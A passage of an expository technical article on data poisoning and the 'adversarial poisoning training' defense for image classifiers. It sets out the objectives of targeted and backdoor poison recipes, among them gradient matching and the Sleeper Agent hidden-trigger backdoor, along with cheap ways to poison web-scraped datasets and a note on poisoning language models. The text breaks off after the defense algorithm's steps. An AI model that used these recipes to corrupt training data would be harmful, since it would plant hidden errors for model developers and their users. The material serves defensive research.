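# Adversarial poisoning training: defending a model by training it on simulated poisons

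## Data poisoning and what a defense must achieve

In a data poisoning attack, an attacker alters part of a machine-learning model's training data so that the trained model makes errors the attacker wants. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) introduced adversarial poisoning training, a defense for image classifiers. The defender crafts fresh poisons in every batch of training data and trains the network to classify correctly despite them. The paper also calls this defense "poison immunity" and "adversarial poisoning".

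Poisoning happens before the model is in use. Adversarial examples, the better-known threat, come later, when the attacker alters an input to the finished model without interfering with its training. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) sorts attacks by the direction in which damage travels between data and model, and classifies poisoning as data-to-model, along with harmful fine-tuning and jailbreaks.

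### Training in batches, and who supplies the data

An image classifier is a function with a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters, written $\theta$. It takes in the pixels of an image and gives back a probability for each class. A loss function $L(\theta, x, y)$ measures how badly it does on an image $x$ with label $y$; the loss is low when the right class gets a high probability. Training lowers the average loss by gradient descent. The training program draws a small random batch of $n$ images, works out in which direction of parameter space the loss on that batch rises fastest (the gradient), and moves $\theta$ a short way in the opposite direction:

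$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_\theta L(\theta, x_i, y_i)$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the length of the step. The program then takes another step with the next batch, and continues until it has gone through the whole dataset, usually many times.

The running example is CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. According to Krizhevsky, in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, it has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes, such as bird, dog and truck, with 5,000 training images per class. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels. Geiping and colleagues train a ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image network, on CIFAR-10 in batches of 128 for 40 passes, or about 15,600 updates of $\theta$. Every training image enters the sum above once per pass, so someone who plants an image in the set affects 40 of those updates without needing access to the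 training computer.

If developers take every photograph themselves, only an insider can plant an image. But large modern datasets are scraped automatically from the open web, and nobody can check billions of examples by hand. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two cheap ways for an outsider to poison them. The first exploits the fact that many image datasets, including LAION-400M, are lists of web addresses with captions, from which developers download the pictures later. When the domain behind an address expires, anyone can buy it and serve a different picture. The researchers estimated that controlling 0.01% of LAION-400M would cost $60, and that $1,000 would have bought control of at least 0.02% to 0.79% of the images in each of ten datasets. The second way is to edit Wikipedia. Its editors revert most vandalism within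 minutes, but the snapshots that model developers download capture articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can make a malicious edit just before an article is captured.

Carlini and colleagues showed that attackers could tamper with web-scale datasets, but they knew of no real attack on one when they wrote. Six of the ten datasets have since adopted their remedy for swapped images, a cryptographic fingerprint for each file. Smaller systems have been attacked. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which users poisoned within a day in 2016; mass mailings meant to corrupt Gmail's spam filter; and doctored ransomware samples submitted to the VirusTotal malware service. All of these systems kept learning from new user data after release. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) describes a more recent campaign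 that asks website owners to hide links to faulty code where AI companies' crawlers will collect it.

### Three aims of attack

Poison Fountain is an attempt at an *availability* attack, meaning its organizers want the resulting models to be worse at everything. Availability attacks are the oldest kind of data poisoning. Their weakness is that a general drop in accuracy shows up in the ordinary tests developers run before release, and developers can then look for the cause.

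A *targeted* attack aims to make the trained network misclassify one particular image, the target, without affecting overall performance. The attacker also chooses the wrong class, called the adversarial label. For example, the attacker may want the network to classify a certain photograph of a bird as a dog. Once the network is in use, the attacker submits the photograph unaltered. If the attack works cleanly, the network still classifies other birds as birds. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so even if the target were among them, the error would change measured accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. Zhu (2019) notes in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* that nobody could detect such an attack by looking at overall accuracy.

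*Backdoor* attacks are more reusable. The attacker teaches the network to associate a trigger, such as a small patch of pixels in a corner, with the adversarial label. The network behaves normally without the trigger, but when the trigger is present it can assign a large share of images to the attacker's class, including images the attacker had never seen when planting the poison. However, *Bullseye Polytope* (2020), a paper on targeted attacks, points out that a backdoor attacker has to manipulate the input at test time as well as the training data. That may be easy if the attacker can put a sticker on an object, or impossible if somebody else takes and submits the photograph.

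Adversarial poisoning training is meant to defend against targeted and backdoor attacks. Geiping and colleagues explain this focus by noting that a defender can measure the damage from an availability attack and adjust the training until it goes away, but can't do this when the target or trigger is hidden. The defense therefore has to run all the time, so its drawbacks affect training on clean datasets as well as poisoned ones.

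### Poisons with correct labels

The crudest way to get the bird classified as a dog is to add copies of the photograph to the training data with the label "dog". The attacker must control the labels to do this, and it is easy to catch because anyone who looks at the picture can see that the label is wrong. Researchers therefore concentrate on *clean-label* poisoning, in which the attacker can change images but does not control how someone else labels them. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) showed in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* that such attacks work on neural networks.

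In the running example, the attacker slightly alters the pixels of ordinary dog pictures. The pictures still look like dogs, and a human checker will rightly label them "dog". But the attacker computes the alteration so that a network trained on these pictures will also label the target bird "dog". A method of computing the alteration is called a recipe, and feature collision and gradient matching are two examples. *MetaPoison* (2020), which introduced another recipe, describes clean-label poisons as images that appear unmodified and correctly labeled. It calls the attacks "insidiously hard to detect" because they often change the network's output on one specific target without changing its behavior on other inputs.

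Backdoor attacks can be dirty-label or clean-label. In the first demonstrations, the attacker stamped a patch on some images and changed their labels to the adversarial one. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) classes this as "dirty-label". Clean-label backdoors keep the true label. According to NIST, they typically need more poisoned samples, but their assumptions about the attacker are more realistic.

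### How to measure an attack

An attacker who could change the training data without limit could make the model do anything, so every experiment sets limits. The *perturbation bound* $\varepsilon$ is the most that any pixel value in a poisoned image may differ from the original. CIFAR-10 stores each pixel as three color values between 0 and 255, for a total of 3,072 values per image. With $\varepsilon = 16$, the usual bound in this literature, each value may go up or down by at most 16, about 6% of the full range. In symbols, a poisoned image $x'$ must satisfy $\lVert x' - x \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon$, where $x$ is the original image and the norm is the size of the largest single change.

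The *poison budget* is the share of the training set that the attacker may alter. A budget of 1% on CIFAR-10 means 500 images, so a batch of 128 contains between one and two of them on average. If all 500 are dogs, they make up a tenth of the dog class. This budget is generous to the attacker, since Carlini and colleagues cite attacks on uncurated web data that succeed with as little as 0.001% of the examples. For language models, Anand (2026) reports in *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* that fewer than 300 poisoned files can be enough. Geiping and colleagues deliberately chose strong attacks, arguing that almost any change to the training will stop an attack that barely works, so stopping one proves little.

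The bound is the more questionable of the two limits because it fits an attacker who expects someone to look at the images. Nobody inspects the images in a scraped dataset, and an attacker who buys an expired domain can serve any image from it. A defense tuned to $\varepsilon = 16$ is therefore suited to data that has had at least some inspection.

Two numbers describe the outcome. *Clean accuracy* is the share of ordinary, unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly. *Poison success rate* is the share of attacks that end in the adversarial label. For a backdoor, one trained network yields a rate by itself, since the experimenter can put the trigger on many test images (1,000 in the experiments of Geiping and colleagues) and count. If $T(x)$ stands for the image $x$ with the trigger added, $f_\theta$ for the trained network and $y_{\text{adv}}$ for the adversarial label, the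 two quantities are

$$\text{clean accuracy} = \Pr\big[f_\theta(x) = y\big], \qquad \text{poison success} = \Pr\big[f_\theta(T(x)) = y_{\text{adv}}\big].$$

A targeted attack on a single image either succeeds or fails, so estimating its success rate requires repeating the whole experiment with a new target, a new adversarial label, a new choice of images to poison and a newly trained network. Geiping and colleagues run 20 such trials and count a success only when the network gives the target the adversarial label. With 20 trials, one more success raises the measured rate by five percentage points, and even zero successes would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as high as about 14%.

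Success also depends heavily on what the victim does with the poisoned data. There are three settings:

- **Transfer.** The victim takes a network that somebody has already trained, freezes all of it except the last layer, and trains that layer on the poisoned data. The frozen part turns each image into a list of numbers, its features, and an attacker who knows the frozen part can calculate these features exactly.
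- **Fine-tuning.** The victim starts from an existing network but retrains all its layers, so the features shift while the attack is under way.
- **From scratch.** The victim trains a whole new network from random starting values. The attacker has to craft poisons that work on a network that does not exist yet.

The settings are listed from easiest to hardest for the attacker. Shafahi and colleagues needed a single poisoned image in the transfer setting and around 50 when the victim trained the whole network. *MetaPoison* was the first clean-label attack to succeed against deep networks trained from scratch. Difficulty can also vary within a setting. The benchmark in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020) uses a frozen network trained on a different dataset, CIFAR-100. Geiping and colleagues use one already trained on CIFAR-10 itself, because they think this makes the attack easier and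 so suits a test of a defense.

### Adversarial training, the model for the defense

The defense borrows its structure from a method against test-time attacks. Mere training makes the average loss small on the images as they are. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed making it small on the worst version of each image that an attacker could produce:

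$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

For an image $x$ with true label $y$ from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$, the inner maximization is the attacker's problem: finding the permitted change $\delta$ that raises the loss most. The set $\mathcal{S}$ contains all permitted changes, for instance every change within the bound $\varepsilon$. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages this worst loss over the data. The outer minimization is the defender's problem of choosing the parameters $\theta$ that make the average as small as possible.

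The training program alternates between the two. For each batch, it changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss, clips any change that exceeds the bound, and repeats this a few times. It then takes a normal gradient step on the altered images with their true labels. Mądry and colleagues point out that a small worst-case loss would guarantee that no permitted change could fool the network. But the program finds only an approximate worst case, and they show by experiment, without proving it, that the approximation is good. NIST still counts adversarial training among the few defenses against test-time attacks that have held up, but notes that it usually lowers accuracy on clean data and takes a lot of computation.

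Poisoning does not quite fit the formula. The inner maximization alters an image to raise the loss on that same image, but a poisoned image of a dog need not cause any error on the dog. Instead, it causes the trained model to misclassify a different image, such as a bird, that the attacker never altered. Geiping and colleagues still alternate between an attack and a training step, but they use a poisoning attack for the inner maximization. Below, "ordinary adversarial training" means the original version, in which the changes raise the loss on the altered image itself.

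### What a defense has to show

Geiping and colleagues sort existing defenses into three families. Filtering tries to find poisoned examples and remove or clean them before training. Robust training changes the training procedure so that it produces a sound network even from poisoned data. Model repair tries to undo the damage in a network that may already be poisoned, for example by removing neurons that stay inactive on clean images.

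Adversarial poisoning training is a form of robust training. It does not require knowing which images are poisoned or having a reserve of data that is certainly clean, which helps when the whole dataset came from the web. Whether it is worth using depends on three things. The first is how far it lowers the poison success rate when the attacker uses the same recipe that the defender simulated. The second is how much it reduces clean accuracy and lengthens training, since both effects apply to every model, attacked or not. The third is whether it also protects against recipes that the defender never simulated, and against attackers who know the defense and design around it. This last question is the hardest to settle by experiment, because the defender has to pick a recipe to train against before knowing what the attacker will use.

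## How targeted poisons and hidden triggers are computed

Adversarial poisoning training needs a poisoning attack that can run inside each batch, and Geiping and colleagues borrowed theirs from earlier papers. These recipes are all ways of approximating one mathematical problem. Suppose the training set has $N$ images and the attacker may alter the first $P$ of them, adding a perturbation $\delta_i$ to image $x_i$. Let $x_t$ be the target and $y_{\text{adv}}$ the adversarial label. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, the paper that introduced gradient matching, write the attacker's problem as

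$$\min_{\delta \in \mathcal{C}} L\big(\theta(\delta),\, x_t,\, y_{\text{adv}}\big) \quad \text{such that} \quad \theta(\delta) \in \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(\theta,\, x_i + \delta_i,\, y_i)$$

The right-hand side describes the victim, who trains normally on the altered images with their correct labels and obtains parameters $\theta(\delta)$. The left-hand side describes the attacker, who wants perturbations that make this trained network give the target the adversarial label. The set $\mathcal{C}$ contains the permitted perturbations, which change each pixel value by at most $\varepsilon$ and are zero for every image the attacker doesn't control. In the running example, the 500 altered images are dogs and the target is a bird. The loss on the left is called the adversarial loss, and the loss on the right is called the training loss.

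The problem has two levels because each candidate set of poisons requires its own training run. To solve it by gradient descent, the attacker would have to differentiate back through every update of the victim's training, about 15,600 in the running example. That is infeasible for deep networks, and the attacker also doesn't know the victim's random starting values or the order of the batches. Each recipe therefore replaces the two-level problem with an easier one.

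### Feature collision

Shafahi and colleagues avoid simulating the training by assuming that most of the network stays fixed. Let $\phi(x)$ be the features of image $x$ that reach the last layer. The attacker picks a base image $b$ from the adversarial class, here a dog, and computes the poison

$$x_p = \arg\min_{x}\; \lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x_t) \rVert_2^2 + \beta\, \lVert x - b \rVert_2^2$$

The first term pulls the poison's features toward the target's, and the second keeps its pixels close to those of the base image. The number $\beta$ sets the balance between them. The resulting picture still looks like a dog, but its features are nearly those of the bird. When the victim retrains the last layer, the boundary between the classes must move to put the poison on the dog side. Because the target's features are so similar, it ends up on that side too.

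Shafahi and colleagues tested this on a network that distinguished dogs from fish, retraining only the last layer. They ran 1,099 trials with a single poison each, and all succeeded. The boundary rotated by 23 degrees on average, while test accuracy fell by only 0.2%. They acknowledge that the task was unusually favorable to the attacker. The last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights and only 1,801 training images, so it was certain to fit every image, including the poison.

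The attacker must know $\phi$ exactly, and $\phi$ must not change. When Shafahi and colleagues retrained all the layers of a small CIFAR-10 network, the early layers changed until the poison's features were back among those of its own class, while the target's features stayed where they were and the boundary barely rotated. In this setting they needed about 50 poisons, each with a faint copy of the target blended into it, and the attack still succeeded at most 60% of the time.

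### Surrounding the target

Zhu considered an attacker who doesn't know the victim's network and has to craft poisons on several substitutes. A poison that collides with the target in every substitute has to meet so many conditions that traces of the target become visible in the poison image. In one example, a fish's tail appeared in a picture of a hook.

The Convex Polytope recipe loosens the requirement by having several poisons enclose the target in feature space. This works because the last layer is linear. Its score for "dog" over "bird" has the form $w \cdot \phi(x) + b_0$, with weights $w$ and a constant $b_0$. Suppose the target's features are a weighted average of the features of $k$ poisons, with weights $c_j \ge 0$ that add up to 1. Then

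$$w \cdot \phi(x_t) + b_0 = \sum_{j=1}^{k} c_j \big( w \cdot \phi(x_j) + b_0 \big)$$

If the network classifies every poison as a dog, each bracket is positive, so the target's score is positive too. Zhu proves that the reverse also holds: only a target inside the region spanned by the poisons has this guarantee for every linear classifier. With $m$ substitute networks, the objective is

$$\min_{\{x_j\},\,\{c^{(i)}\}} \;\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{\big\lVert \phi^{(i)}(x_t) - \sum_{j=1}^{k} c_j^{(i)} \phi^{(i)}(x_j) \big\rVert^2}{\big\lVert \phi^{(i)}(x_t) \big\rVert^2}$$

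with every poison within $\varepsilon$ of its original image. In words, the recipe measures in each substitute how far the target lies from the nearest weighted average of the poisons, and moves the poisons to shrink that distance. The weights may differ from one substitute to another. Zhu reports success rates above 50% against unknown networks with 1% of the training set poisoned.

The objective reaches zero as soon as the target is inside the region, so the target tends to end up near the edge. Imagine a single feature, with poisons at 0 and 10 and the target at 0.5. Convex Polytope is satisfied with weights of 0.95 and 0.05, but if the target's feature is lower by 1 in the victim's network, it falls outside. *Bullseye Polytope* fixes every weight at $1/k$, so that the poisons keep moving until their plain average reaches the target:

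$$\min_{\{x_j\}} \;\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{\big\lVert \phi^{(i)}(x_t) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \phi^{(i)}(x_j) \big\rVert^2}{\big\lVert \phi^{(i)}(x_t) \big\rVert^2}$$

Compared with Convex Polytope, this raised the average success rate by 7.44% when the victim retrained only the last layer and by 26.75% when the victim retrained the whole model. It is also faster because the program no longer searches for the weights. Making ten poisons took seven minutes, compared with 603 for Convex Polytope. The attacker can also use several photographs of one object as targets. When the victim retrained only the last layer, poisons made this way worked on new photographs of the object 49.56% of the time.

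Both recipes are built for a victim who starts from an existing network. To train the substitutes, the attacker needs data similar to what that network was trained on.

### Looking two steps ahead

*MetaPoison* keeps the two-level problem but simulates only a short stretch of the victim's training. Let $X_c$ be the clean images and $X_p$ the poisons. From the current parameters $\theta_0$ of a surrogate network, the program takes two ordinary training steps and then adjusts the poisons:

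$$\begin{aligned} \theta_1 &= \theta_0 - \alpha \nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}(\theta_0,\, X_c \cup X_p) \\ \theta_2 &= \theta_1 - \alpha \nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}(\theta_1,\, X_c \cup X_p) \\ X_p &\leftarrow X_p - \beta\, \nabla_{X_p} L_{\text{adv}}(\theta_2,\, x_t,\, y_{\text{adv}}) \end{aligned}$$

$\alpha$ is the learning rate of the simulated training, and $\beta$ is the step size for the pixels. Since $\theta_2$ depends on the poisons, the program can differentiate back through both training steps to find which pixel changes would lower the adversarial loss two steps later. *MetaPoison* argues that a short simulation is better than a long one, because the first steps capture most of the useful gradient, while later steps add numerical error and fit the poisons too closely to one training run.

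Poisons crafted on a single surrogate network at a single stage of training failed to steer newly initialized networks. To attack a victim who trains from scratch, *MetaPoison* therefore averages the adversarial loss over 24 surrogates at different stages. It trains each surrogate a little further between updates of the poisons, and restarts it from new random weights when it finishes its training schedule. Geiping and colleagues estimate in *Witches' Brew* that this takes as much computation as roughly 8,900 passes through the dataset in ordinary training.

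### Matching gradients

If the attacker could insert the target itself with the wrong label, every training step on it would directly lower the adversarial loss. The idea behind *Witches' Brew* is to craft clean-label poisons that push the parameters in the same direction. The recipe takes one network trained on clean data, holds its parameters $\theta$ fixed, and minimizes

$$\mathcal{B}(\delta, \theta) = 1 - \frac{\Big\langle \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x_t, y_{\text{adv}}),\; \sum_{i=1}^{P} \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x_i + \delta_i, y_i) \Big\rangle}{\Big\lVert \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x_t, y_{\text{adv}}) \Big\rVert \cdot \Big\lVert \sum_{i=1}^{P} \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x_i + \delta_i, y_i) \Big\rVert}$$

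The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the gradient for the target with the adversarial label and the sum of the gradients for the poisons with their correct labels. The objective is 0 when the two point the same way, 1 when they are perpendicular and 2 when they are opposed. Geiping and colleagues match only the direction because the gradients' lengths change too much during training to match throughout. The program makes 250 updates to the pixels, clipping each pixel's change to $\varepsilon$. It does this from eight random starts and keeps the poisons with the lowest objective.

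They also prove that if the angle between the victim's training gradient and the adversarial gradient stays clearly below 90 degrees, and the steps are small enough, each step lowers the adversarial loss. This explains how the attack works but doesn't guarantee success, because the attacker aligned the gradients at only one $\theta$ and the victim passes through thousands of others. The evidence that the alignment carries over is experimental. The average cosine between the two gradients stayed positive throughout the training of a poisoned ResNet-18, while in a clean one it was consistently negative.

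Poisons also carry over less well when the victim randomly crops and flips its training images, as most victims do. This alone cut the success rate from 100% to 32.5%. Applying the same kind of random changes while crafting the poisons raised it back to 91.25%. The attacker in these tests knows the type of network the victim uses, but not the network's starting values or the order of the batches.

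Geiping and colleagues compared the recipes against victims trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 1%:

| Recipe | Small 6-layer network, $\varepsilon = 32$ | ResNet-18, $\varepsilon = 16$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | 86.25% | 90.00% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 78.75% | 3.75% |
| Poison Frogs | 52.50% | 1.25% |
| MetaPoison | 35.00% | 42.50% |

The figures come from ten targets, with eight victims trained for each. They probably understate MetaPoison's effectiveness, because its settings were designed for a smaller bound combined with a slight color shift. Both feature-based recipes do so badly on ResNet-18 that such details can't explain it, but they don't do badly in every test. On the benchmark of *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, which also includes the larger TinyImageNet dataset, *Bullseye Polytope* reports 44% success for its recipe against victims trained from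 scratch, 12% higher than gradient matching.

### When only the last layer learns

Gradient matching and feature collision look like different ideas, but they nearly coincide when the victim retrains only the last layer. That layer multiplies the features by a weight matrix $W$ to get one score per class, and turns the scores into probabilities $p$. For the usual cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_y$, the derivative with respect to the scores is $p - e_y$, where $e_y$ is a vector with a 1 for the label's class and 0 elsewhere. Each score is a weighted sum of the features, so the chain rule gives

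$$\nabla_W L = (p - e_y)\, \phi(x)^{\mathsf T}$$

The gradient is a table in which every row is the feature list times a number. For two images $x$ and $x'$ with the same label, the cosine between the gradients splits into a product:

$$\cos(\nabla_W L,\, \nabla_W L') = \cos(p - e_y,\; p' - e_y)\cdot \cos(\phi(x),\, \phi(x'))$$

With two classes, the probabilities add up to 1, so $p - e_y$ is $(1 - p_y)$ times $(-1, 1)$ when the label is the first class. If $x$ and $x'$ share a label, their vectors therefore point the same way, so the first cosine is 1 and the cosine between the gradients equals the cosine between the features. They share a label in the attack because the poisons come from the adversarial class and the objective gives the target that same label.

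Suppose a last layer has two features and the classes dog and bird. The target bird has features $(3, 4)$, and the network gives it a 10% probability of being a dog. A poisoned dog picture has features $(4, 3)$ and a 60% probability. With the label "dog" for both, the gradients are

$$\begin{pmatrix} -0.9 \\ 0.9 \end{pmatrix}(3,\,4) = \begin{pmatrix} -2.7 & -3.6 \\ 2.7 & 3.6 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \begin{pmatrix} -0.4 \\ 0.4 \end{pmatrix}(4,\,3) = \begin{pmatrix} -1.6 & -1.2 \\ 1.6 & 1.2 \end{pmatrix}$$

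Multiplying matching entries and adding gives 17.28. The product of the two lengths is 18, so the cosine is 0.96. The cosine of the features alone is also $(3 \cdot 4 + 4 \cdot 3)/(5 \cdot 5) = 0.96$.

One training step on the poison with a learning rate of 0.1 raises the target's probability of being a dog from 10% to about 43%. The same layer classifies an unaltered dog picture with features $(5, 0)$ as a dog with 99.7% certainty. This picture's cosine with the target is 0.6, but a step on it raises the target's probability by less than a tenth of a percentage point, because an image the network already classifies correctly with high confidence produces almost no gradient. An effective poison therefore has to point in a similar direction to the target and have a label that the network is unsure of.

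Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, make the same connection, noting that a linear layer's gradient is proportional to its features. Liu, Yang and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise*, call matching gradients and matching features equivalent in transfer learning, which is slightly too strong because the cosine ignores length. A poison with features $(8, 6)$ would align with the target as well as $(4, 3)$ does, but it would be too far away for feature collision. With more than two classes, the factor $\cos(p - e_y,\, p' - e_y)$ can also drop below 1, though never below one half when the labels agree.

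Gradient matching also sums the gradients of all the poisons before it takes the cosine. In the two-class case, this sum points in the same direction as a weighted average of the poisons' features, with the most weight on the poisons the network is least sure about. On the last layer, gradient matching is therefore closest to the polytope recipes, which also steer an average of the poisons toward the target.

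### Why training from scratch is harder to attack

Matching features is not enough when the victim trains every layer, because the early layers can learn to separate the poison from the target, as they did in the experiments of Shafahi and colleagues. Gradient matching covers all the layers, but the attacker then has far more values to match. For a ResNet-18, the gradient has about 11 million entries, one per parameter, compared with 512 features before the last layer. A CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 pixel values to adjust, each by at most $\varepsilon$.

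Yang and colleagues took sets of 500 poisons and looked for the smallest subset that was enough for the attack to succeed. This subset contained around 90% of the poisons in the transfer setting but only 8% when the model was trained from scratch, because most images could not be changed enough within the bound to bring their gradients close to the target's.

Poisons also succeed less often when the attacker crafts them on a different type of network from the victim's. In tests at $\varepsilon = 8$, poisons that Geiping and colleagues crafted on a ResNet-18 succeeded in 45% of trials against another ResNet-18, but in only 8% against VGG11, an older design. Crafting them on a mixture of networks that included VGG11 raised the success rate against VGG11 to 35%.

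### Hiding a trigger

The same methods can plant a backdoor. Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, keep the trigger patch out of the training data altogether. Let $s$ be an image from the source class, the class the attacker wants the network to misclassify, so that $T(s)$ is the same image with the trigger. For a base image $b$ from the adversarial class, the attacker solves

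$$\min_{z}\; \lVert \phi(z) - \phi(T(s)) \rVert_2^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad \lVert z - b \rVert_\infty < \varepsilon$$

This is feature collision, except that a source image with the trigger patch replaces the target. The poison $z$ looks like an ordinary member of the adversarial class, but its features resemble those of the patched image.

One such poison would tie the backdoor to one image and one patch position, so Saha and colleagues craft many together. In each round, the program draws new source images, pastes the trigger at random positions, pairs each patched image with a poison nearby in feature space, and moves that poison a step closer to it. The researchers added 100 poisons to 800 clean images of the adversarial class and fine-tuned a network to tell the two classes apart. A trigger covering less than 2% of the image could cut accuracy on new source images from 98% to 40%.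 Like feature collision, the attack requires the victim to start from a network the attacker knows, and it fails when the victim trains from scratch.

Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *Sleeper Agent*, overcame this limit by replacing feature collision with gradient matching. Their adversarial loss averages over the source class $\mathcal{D}_s$, with the trigger on every image:

$$L_{\text{adv}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim \mathcal{D}_s}\big[ L(\theta,\, T(x),\, y_{\text{adv}}) \big]$$

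The attacker then aligns the poisons' training gradient with the gradient of this loss, using the same cosine objective as *Witches' Brew*. Because it is harder to get a whole class misclassified than one image, Souri and colleagues added two techniques. They poison the images with the largest training gradients, which have the most influence on the network. They also retrain the surrogate on the poisoned data several times during crafting, so that it behaves more like the victim's final network. Together, these techniques raised the success rate by more than 250%.

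A ResNet-18 trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisons and $\varepsilon = 16$ assigned the adversarial label to 85.27% of triggered source images. Its accuracy on ordinary images was 92.16%, compared with 92.31% for a clean network. With 50 poisons, the attack succeeded on 24.71% of the triggered images.

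## The game between attacker and defender, and the training algorithm

A defender can run any of these recipes as easily as an attacker, using images from their own training set. Geiping and colleagues treat the defense as a game between an attacker and a defender who know very different things.

### What each side knows

The attacker moves first. Before training begins, the attacker picks a target and an adversarial label, alters some images within the poison budget and the bound $\varepsilon$, and then has no further influence.

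Geiping and colleagues assume a well-informed attacker who nevertheless doesn't know the starting values of the victim's network or the order of its batches. In the workshop version of their paper, the attacker trains a surrogate network with the same defense and settings as the victim. In the fine-tuning and transfer cases, the attacker has an exact copy of the defended network from which the victim starts.

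The defender receives the dataset after the attacker has finished with it. The defender doesn't know which images are poisoned, how many there are, or which image is the target, and has no separate clean data. The defender chooses how to train, including which recipe to simulate and what bound $\varepsilon$ to use. This $\varepsilon$ is a guess about the attacker, who may exceed it.

The defender doesn't know the target, so the training program uses some of the images in each batch as *surrogate targets* and alters others to make *simulated poisons* against them. If the real target is a fairly typical photograph of a bird, learning to protect many other photographs might also protect that one.

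The defender has no clean data, so the program sometimes alters an image that the attacker has already altered. If both use $\varepsilon = 16$, a pixel value can differ from the original by as much as 32. Real poisons can also be among the surrogate targets. But with a budget of 1%, a batch of 128 contains only one or two real poisons, so nearly all the images in the simulation are clean, even though the defender can't tell which.

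### From the attacker's problem to the defender's

The defender's wish is easy to write down. Let $A(\delta)$ be the parameters that a training procedure $A$ produces when the attacker has added perturbations $\delta$ to the training set. The defender would like the procedure that solves

$$\min_{A}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x_t,\,y_t)}\Big[ L\big(A(\delta^*),\, x_t,\, y_t\big) \Big] \quad \text{such that} \quad \delta^* \in \arg\min_{\delta \in \mathcal{C}} L\big(A(\delta),\, x_t,\, y_{\text{adv}}\big)$$

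Here $x_t$ is a target with true label $y_t$. The defender, on the left, looks for a procedure under which the network still gives targets their true labels. The attacker, on the right, chooses the perturbations that work best against that procedure.

Nobody can solve this for a deep network, because evaluating even one candidate procedure would require the defender to first solve the attacker's two-level problem, which is already infeasible. The attack recipes avoid that difficulty by replacing the fully trained parameters with something available during crafting, such as the parameters of one clean network. A defender can make the same substitution. Attacker and defender both try to steer the parameters $\theta$ by changing the images in the training batches, so an algorithm written for the attacker computes the kind of change the defender needs for the simulation.

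Suppose that a recipe minimizes some objective $L_{\text{adv}}$, which depends on the poisons, the targets and the current parameters. Geiping and colleagues arrive at

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\substack{(x_p,\,y_p)\sim\mathcal{D}\\(x_t,\,y_t)\sim\mathcal{D}}}\Big[ L(\theta,\, x_p + \delta_p,\, y_p) + L(\theta,\, x_t + \delta_t,\, y_t) \Big]$$

$$\text{such that} \quad (\delta_p,\, \delta_t) \in \arg\min_{\delta_p,\,\delta_t \in \mathcal{S}} L_{\text{adv}}(x_p + \delta_p,\; x_t + \delta_t,\; \theta)$$

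The image $x_p$ becomes a simulated poison, and $x_t$ serves as a surrogate target. The second line crafts the attack against the current network. The first line then trains the parameters to give both images their true labels despite the attack.

The perturbation $\delta_t$ accounts for attacks that also alter the target. In gradient matching, $\delta_t$ is zero and $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the cosine objective from *Witches' Brew*. The workshop version describes this attack as minimizing the cosine similarity, presumably by mistake, since the attack maximizes it. For a simple backdoor, $\delta_p$ and $\delta_t$ are the same randomly drawn patch, so there is nothing to optimize.

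Ordinary adversarial training is a special case of this formula. If $L_{\text{adv}}$ is minus the sum of the two classification losses, minimizing it raises the loss on each altered image, and the two lines together become the formula of Mądry and colleagues, applied to two images at once. Geiping and colleagues therefore call their version a strict generalization.

In ordinary adversarial training, the attacker raises the same loss that the defender lowers, so their aims are exactly opposed. The poisoning game loses this useful property. The attacker wants the target classified as a dog, and the defender wants it classified as a bird. With ten classes, both can make progress at the same time for a while. For example, if the network's probabilities for the target move from 40% bird, 10% dog and 50% cat to 60% bird, 30% dog and 10% cat, both sides are better off.

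Mądry and colleagues could use Danskin's theorem, which lets a program that has found the worst change to an image treat the altered image as fixed while it computes the gradient for $\theta$. The theorem requires the attacker to maximize the same loss that the defender minimizes, so it doesn't cover the poisoning version. The gradient of the full formula would include another term for how a change in $\theta$ alters the poisons that the attacker would craft next. That term would favor networks that are harder to poison, but the algorithm leaves it out. Any resistance therefore has to come indirectly, from repeated training on new poisons.

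### The algorithm

The training program repeats five steps until it has gone through the dataset the planned number of times:

1. It draws a batch of $n$ images with their labels.
2. It splits the batch at random. Each image becomes a simulated poison with probability $s$, the split probability, and otherwise a surrogate target.
3. It picks an adversarial label for the surrogate targets.
4. It runs the attack recipe, changing the simulated poisons within $\varepsilon$ so that training on them would push the surrogate targets toward the adversarial label.
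5. It puts the two parts back together, gives every image its original label, and updates the network once.

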